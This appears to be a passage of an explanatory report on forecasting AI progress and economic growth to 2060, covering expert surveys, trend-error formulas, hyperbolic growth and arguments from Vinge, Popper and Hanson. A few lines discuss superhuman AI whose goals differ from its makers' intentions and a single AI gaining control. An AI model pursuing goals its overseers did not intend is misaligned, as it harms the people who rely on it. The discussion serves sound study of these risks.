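The panel gave those answers before most of the year's surprises. Before the survey closed, AI had nearly reached the level on coding tasks that the panel had forecast for the end of 2026. The panel's next survey on AGI may well produce earlier dates, and by the test above the panellists should already have allowed for that.

Forecasts of economic growth vary less than forecasts of AI. A study published in 2026 by Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents expected almost no extra growth if AI progresses slowly and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it progresses moderately. Even with rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*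 (Chivers, 2026) adds that in the fastest scenarios a smaller share of people would have or want a job.

Official projections are lower still. The US Congressional Budget Office's 2025 long-term outlook projected that output would grow by less than 2% a year on average through 2055. This roughly extends past trends, but with a slower-growing workforce.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Could anyone score it before 2035? |
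|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and his group, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researchers in 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Yes, from 2031 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI capable of 90% of knowledge jobs: 50% by 2034 | Yes, as a probability |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | No, but his 20% for an explosion before 2029, yes |
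| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of 2042 for every task, 2098 for every occupation | Only if it happens early |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median of 2047 for AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | Only if it happens early |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Median of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | Only if it happens early |
| Economists and superforecasters, 2026 | Growth of 4% a year or less, even with rapid AI progress | Partly, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
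| Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | American growth under 2% a year to 2055 | Only the first ten years |

The biggest disagreement in the table is about what happens to the economy after AI can do most work. If output grows by 4% a year from 2035, it will be 2.7 times as large by 2060, compared with about 700 times as large under explosive growth of 30% a year. Moving the date of full automation by ten years matters much less than which of those growth rates occurs. That depends mostly on how long weak links and slow adoption hold the economy back.

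### What could be known by 2035?

A median date is hard to score. If full automation hasn't happened by 2040, that won't show Erdil's forecast was wrong, because he gave that outcome a 50% chance. Forecasters can be compared much sooner if they give probabilities for the same earlier date. Alexander gives 50% by 2034, and the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply less than 20% by then, though their definitions differ somewhat.

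A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Alexander will score 0.25 either way. The experts will score under 0.04 if there is no AGI by the end of 2034 and over 0.64 if there is. One event can't show who is well calibrated, but the result would be some evidence for one view of AI over the other.

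Forecasts of AGI are also hard to score because researchers disagree about whether it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said it did, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. LEAP settles this by asking whether most of its own panellists agree that AGI exists, which gives a clear answer even if the majority is wrong.

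More forecasts can be checked in 2030. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave an average chance of 23% to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as AI that outperforms any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

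The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that addressed acceleration more directly. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate for this threefold speed-up was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. METR already estimates a twofold speed-up for Anthropic, so this question could be answered well before 2035.

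These scores will show who was right about AI up to 2030, but they may not show who is right about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone could predict every test score correctly and still misjudge whether those scores lead to factories, medicines and faster growth.

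## Why do errors grow with distance, and is there a point beyond which nothing can be foreseen?

Forecasts get worse with distance because unexpected events accumulate and because a small mistake about the rate of change adds to the error every year. On a steady trend, the errors grow slowly enough for a 25-year forecast to be useful, but on an accelerating trend, the errors accelerate too. Some writers have also argued that part of the future cannot be foreseen, however good the data.

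### Errors on a steady trend

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated the expected error of forecasts that extend the trend in a technology's cost. They assume that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock of typical size σ. With σ = 0.1, a typical shock moves the cost about 10% above or below the trend. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

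Suppose the forecaster estimates the trend from the last $m$ years and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. The variance of the error (the average of its square, in logarithms) is then roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks. They partly cancel, so their combined variance grows only in proportion to the number of years. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend. An estimate from $m$ years of data is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ a year, and this error grows to $\tau\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ after $\tau$ years.

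With σ = 0.1 and 20 years of data, the typical error five years ahead is $0.1\sqrt{5 + 25/20} = 0.25$. Since $e^{0.25} \approx 1.3$, the forecast cost will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.3. At 25 years the same calculation gives 0.75, or a factor of 2.1. About 5% of 25-year forecasts will be off by a factor of more than 4.5. More data would help only up to a point, because even someone who knew the trend exactly would typically be off by a factor of 1.6 after 25 years.

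Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies as if from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only the previous six years of data. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs and so cancel out less. Allowing for this raises the typical error in the example to a factor of 1.4 at five years and 2.8 at 25.

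The real errors are probably larger still. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop.

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The table applies the simple formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, assuming 20 years of data for each.

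| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | σ | Fall over 25 years if the trend holds | Typical error at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American milk | 2% | 0.02 | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 270,000-fold | 6-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 1.3 billion-fold | 500-fold |

In every row the expected fall is larger than the typical error, so the direction of change is much safer to predict than the amount. But if sequencing a genome costs $1,000 today, a 1.3-billion-fold fall would bring the price below a millionth of a dollar. The trend will surely end before the price falls that far, and the formula doesn't predict when.

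Farmer and Lafond also used data up to 2013 to forecast the price of solar panels, which was then $0.82 per watt. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would still cost that much in 2030. By 2019 the price had fallen below 50 cents.

Using a different formula might not reduce the errors much. Wright's law forecasts costs from cumulative production instead of time, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method is far off, the other is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

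### Why an accelerating trend is worse

If growth is hyperbolic, its rate in year $t$ is $1/(b(T-t))$, where $T$ is the explosion date. With $b = 0.56$, growth in 2035 would be 36% if the explosion came in 2040 and 7% if it came in 2060. Both dates fall within Roodman's margin of error, which is 16 years on either side of 2047.

The gap then widens quickly. If both curves start from the same output in 2026, the one that explodes in 2040 has 3.6 times the other's output by 2035 and 47 times by 2039. In 2040 its output becomes infinite, so the comparison is no longer meaningful.

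Small errors in the data grow in the same way. If the economy grows exponentially, a 1% error in its size today stays at 1%. If it grows hyperbolically, its growth rate rises with its size, so the error reaches 2% halfway to the date when the curve goes to infinity, and 10% when a tenth of the time remains.

The estimated explosion date is also sensitive to today's growth rate. With the same $b$, the explosion is 60 years away if growth is 3% a year, but 45 years away if growth is 4%. World growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, so a forecaster who relied on a single year's growth could easily be wrong by 15 years. Under exponential growth, mistaking 3% for 4% would make a 25-year forecast of output only 27% too high.

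A hyperbola therefore has a date beyond which it allows no forecast. The real economy would leave the curve before then, and what happened next would depend on what stopped the acceleration, such as a shortage of energy. Data from before the explosive growth contain little information about that.

### Errors outside the formula

These calculations assume that the forecaster has picked the right kind of curve. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to growth of 3% a year from 2035 to 2060 and a 20% chance to growth of 30%. Output in 2060 would be about twice its 2035 level in the first case and about 700 times in the second. The weighted average is about 140 times, far from either outcome. Better measurement of today's growth would barely improve this forecast, because most of the uncertainty is about which case will happen.

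People also tend to extrapolate a trend just before it slows. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection, the researcher Alexander Chislenko noted that futurists had extrapolated the growth of population and then of energy use, and both slowed. They next extrapolated expansion into space, but moved on to computers before it had time to slow. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

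We can't judge how often trends last from Moore's law, American output and solar panels, since these trends are famous because they lasted. A defender of extending trends cited all three as successes in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. Farmer and Lafond's set of 53 technologies is better evidence, even though they dropped 13 others.

Long chains of assumptions multiply errors. If a forecast is the product of five independent estimates, each typically off by a factor of two, the result will typically be off by a factor of 4.7. If all five are too high by a factor of two, perhaps because the same optimistic person made them, the result is 32 times too high.

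Year-by-year scenarios have a similar weakness, because each year builds on the one before. Kokotajlo told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had meant his first AI scenario to continue through superintelligence, but "basically chickened out" when he reached 2027, because that was when things started to happen.

Finally, people act on forecasts. Chipmakers planned their research around Moore's law, which helped make it true. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. Roodman's employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, aimed to lower the odds of bad futures and raise the odds of good ones. If it succeeds, the people who predicted disaster will look wrong, and nobody will know for certain whether they were.

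Quantities that depend on people's choices are harder to forecast than costs. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar is still far below that share, and they had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to stray from its trend. For several decades, experts who knew the nuclear industry also underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

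### Vinge's wall

The errors described so far blur the distant future, and only the hyperbola has a definite point where foresight ends. Vinge argued in 1993 that there is a real barrier. He wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to an age they could not describe.

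In Vinge's argument, the barrier to prediction comes from better minds, and speed alone would not create it. He called a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If strongly superhuman minds come to shape the world, predicting it in detail would require thinking as well as they do, which we can't. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

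We can predict where a better mind will end up without predicting its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict which moves the chess champion Garry Kasparov will make against a weaker player, but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through a strange city can't guess each turn, but knows that the car will get there.

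Both predictions require knowing what the other person wants and that they are skilled enough to get it. With AI, the goals are the uncertain part, because methods for giving AI the goals its makers intend are still imperfect. Yudkowsky's argument therefore narrows Vinge's problem from foreseeing how a superhuman AI would do things to knowing what it would be trying to do.

Nick Bostrom made a related argument in the 1998 comments. He thought that if the people who create a superintelligence make no serious mistake, it will share their values, and those values will shape the world. He also objected that calling the future unpredictable implies that nobody could know it, not just that nobody does, and that trying to make the change go well would then be pointless. But he accepted that knowing a superintelligence's goal may reveal little about what it would do. Someone who knew that its goal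 was to maximize pleasure in the universe might still have no idea how it would arrange matter to achieve that.

In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated whether we would be like insects trying to understand people. Hal Finney answered that insects predict people fairly well in the few ways that matter to them. For example, butterflies keep away from us, and cockroaches live off our food. This is true but not very comforting, because a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't protect it from pesticide.

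In the same debate, Vinge retreated somewhat, claiming only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He admitted that he liked to speculate about them anyway. Hanson preferred to describe the future as a fog that gradually thickens. In the comments, Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. He added that people can think abstractly, and that groups of people already understand systems too complex for any one person.

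Hanson's argument is convincing about understanding the future but weaker about predicting it. Mathematicians can follow a proof that none of them could have found. Similarly, people in 2060 might understand their world once someone explains it, even though nobody in 2035 could have described it.

### Popper's argument and Hanson's method

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and his argument does not depend on superhuman minds emerging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, it starts from the fact that new knowledge strongly influences history. People cannot use scientific methods to predict their own future discoveries, because anyone who knew what a discovery contained would already have made it. So no society can foresee what it will later know, or the part of its history that depends on that knowledge.

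Popper's argument is a good one about the contents of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out forecasts of when they will come or what they will achieve. In 2025 a forecaster could sensibly put a probability on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing any of the steps. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels without knowing what engineers would invent. The argument works best against predictions of things we don't yet have a concept for, which is why nobody in 1700 could have forecast the number of websites.

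Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend can stop when conditions change. Astronomers can predict the total solar eclipse of 30 April 2060 because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Human societies are not isolated, and their history does not repeat. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, Popper compares history to a single caterpillar. Someone who had watched only that caterpillar, however carefully, would not foresee that it would turn into a butterfly.

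Farmer and Lafond had data on 53 technologies, so they could compare them to learn how often and how far a trend goes wrong. A forecaster of the whole world economy has only one case, which is a further reason to trust a 25-year forecast of battery costs more than a 25-year forecast of world output.

Popper thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, which say that if one thing happens, another will follow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tries to describe a very strange society this way. He assumes that people learn to copy human brains into computers, then applies ordinary economics. For example, if anyone can cheaply copy a good worker, competition should push wages down to about the cost of running another copy. People can follow this reasoning without being as clever as the copies.

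The book also illustrates the method's main weakness. Today's AI systems are not copies of human brains, so much of Hanson's description may never apply. His conclusion about wages might still hold, because it depends only on cheap copying, but conclusions that assume the copies have human feelings might not. A conditional forecast about the 2050s is more likely to be useful if it makes few assumptions.

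Hanson's approach is most useful if no single AI gains control. Yudkowsky's chess example has a clear favourite, which a world with many strong players might lack. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, calls such a world "AI polytheism" and imagines perhaps trillions of AI systems competing economically or militarily. The result might depend more on how they compete than on any one system's goals, and economists and biologists already study competition.

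### What physics rules out

Physical laws apply to superhuman minds too. As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so anything that leaves Earth after 2035 will still be within 25 light-years of it in 2060. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so even at that speed the superintelligence's machines could reach only a tiny part of it by 2060.

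The speed of light also limits communication on Earth. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the planet. To a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as ours, that would feel like seven seconds, and a reply would take another seven. Very fast minds that work together would therefore have a reason to stay close to one another.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If industry on Earth released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much, and its absolute temperature would rise by about 19%, or roughly 50 °C. The planet would become uninhabitable for people long before industry released that much heat.

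Sometimes a limit is close enough to be useful in an ordinary forecast. According to Farmer and Lafond, a typical coal power station is about one-third efficient, so even a spectacular improvement to two-thirds would only halve the coal it needs. The price of solar panels has halved every seven and a half years on average, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend over the past 150 years. Forecasters could therefore foresee that solar panels would become more competitive with coal without knowing anything about the next generation of panels.

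Most limits are much further away. They exclude some futures but leave an enormous range, from today's economy to one thousands of times larger.

### Unimaginable to whom?

In February 2026 Kokotajlo published an analogy for living through a transition to AI that thinks at least a hundred times as fast as people. In it, an ordinary person in England lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. Twyman quotes the analogy at length in *The Approach of the 2030s*.

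In the first year, England changes its official religion three times, but daily life is the same in December as it was in January. Railways appear in January of the fourth year, telephones by July, and aeroplanes by November. In November of the fifth year, everybody starts carrying a smartphone, and a child has to show the narrator how to use one.

The child has no difficulty with the phone. Everything in the story is within human understanding, and people who lived through these centuries at normal speed mostly had decades to get used to each change. The narrator is confused because he or she experiences them too slowly. "Unimaginable" here describes the observer, and the same world can be bewildering to one person and ordinary to another. Clark (2026) describes a milder case in *Import AI 458*. He feels vertigo looking at a chart of AI test scores, where other people just see lines going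 up.

But nobody in 1520 could have described the internet, however fast their own world was changing, because too many discoveries lay in between. How much of a future world we can picture depends more on how much changes than on how many years pass. The table shows how different rates of change would affect how well someone in 2035 could picture 2060.

| Speed of change after 2035 | Years of change by 2060, at today's pace | Comparable to picturing 2020 from |
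|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 25 | 1995 |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 1970 |
| Ten times as fast | 250 | 1770 |
| A hundred times as fast | 2,500 | about 480 BCE |

The lower rows understate the difficulty, because technology changed more slowly before 1800 than it does now. A well-informed person in 1970 could have foreseen cheap computers but still missed much of what people would do with them. A well-informed person in 1770 would have known nothing about electric motors or software. So a tenfold acceleration would make most specific predictions about 2060 hopeless, even without superhuman minds.

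Kokotajlo gave three reasons why his analogy might understate the change. The number of AIs will grow far more than the human population, which rose from 400 million to about 7 billion. The AIs will probably also get faster, and they will get smarter. The last reason matters most here, because it is what Vinge called strong superhumanity. The people of 2020 were better educated than those of 1520 but had much the same brains, and a child could explain the phone to them. It's less clear that anyone could explain the work of a much better mind to us.

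Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that nobody will ever reach the singularity, because it is a horizon that moves as we do. He expected people whose intelligence improves to see further ahead and still think of themselves as ordinary. Vinge agreed that they might see it that way, but compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is hard to describe as the same observer moving forward. Lorrey's argument also applies only to people who keep up with the technology. If AI improves and people don't, the horizon could move closer to us every year.

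### What is still predictable after 25 years

Some forecasts about 2060 are already fairly safe. Everyone aged 25 or over in 2060 will be alive by 2035, so there can't be more of them than there are people alive in 2035. Disease, war or new medicine could change how many of them survive. Farmer and Lafond also report that the prices of more than a hundred minerals have each changed less than tenfold over a century. Explosive growth could break that pattern by raising demand much faster than ever before.

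| Subject | How far a 25-year forecast can go |
|---|---|
| Eclipses and the speed of light | Almost certain |
| Number of people over 25 | A firm upper limit |
| Mineral prices | Probably within a factor of ten, if growth stays ordinary |
| Cost of a technology with a long, steady trend | Typically within a factor of two or three |
| Whether economic growth becomes explosive | A rough probability |
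| When researchers will make a particular breakthrough | Easily wrong by decades |
| What people will do with inventions nobody has thought of | Almost nothing |
| What superhuman AI would do | Little, unless its goals are known |

Even when forecasters can give only a rough probability, they can still check whether their predictions are consistent with each other. A forecast that output will grow by 30% a year from 2035 to 2060, and energy use by 15%, implies that the world will use about 33 times as much energy in 2060 as in 2035. Supplying that energy would require new power stations, which would be visible for years before 2060.
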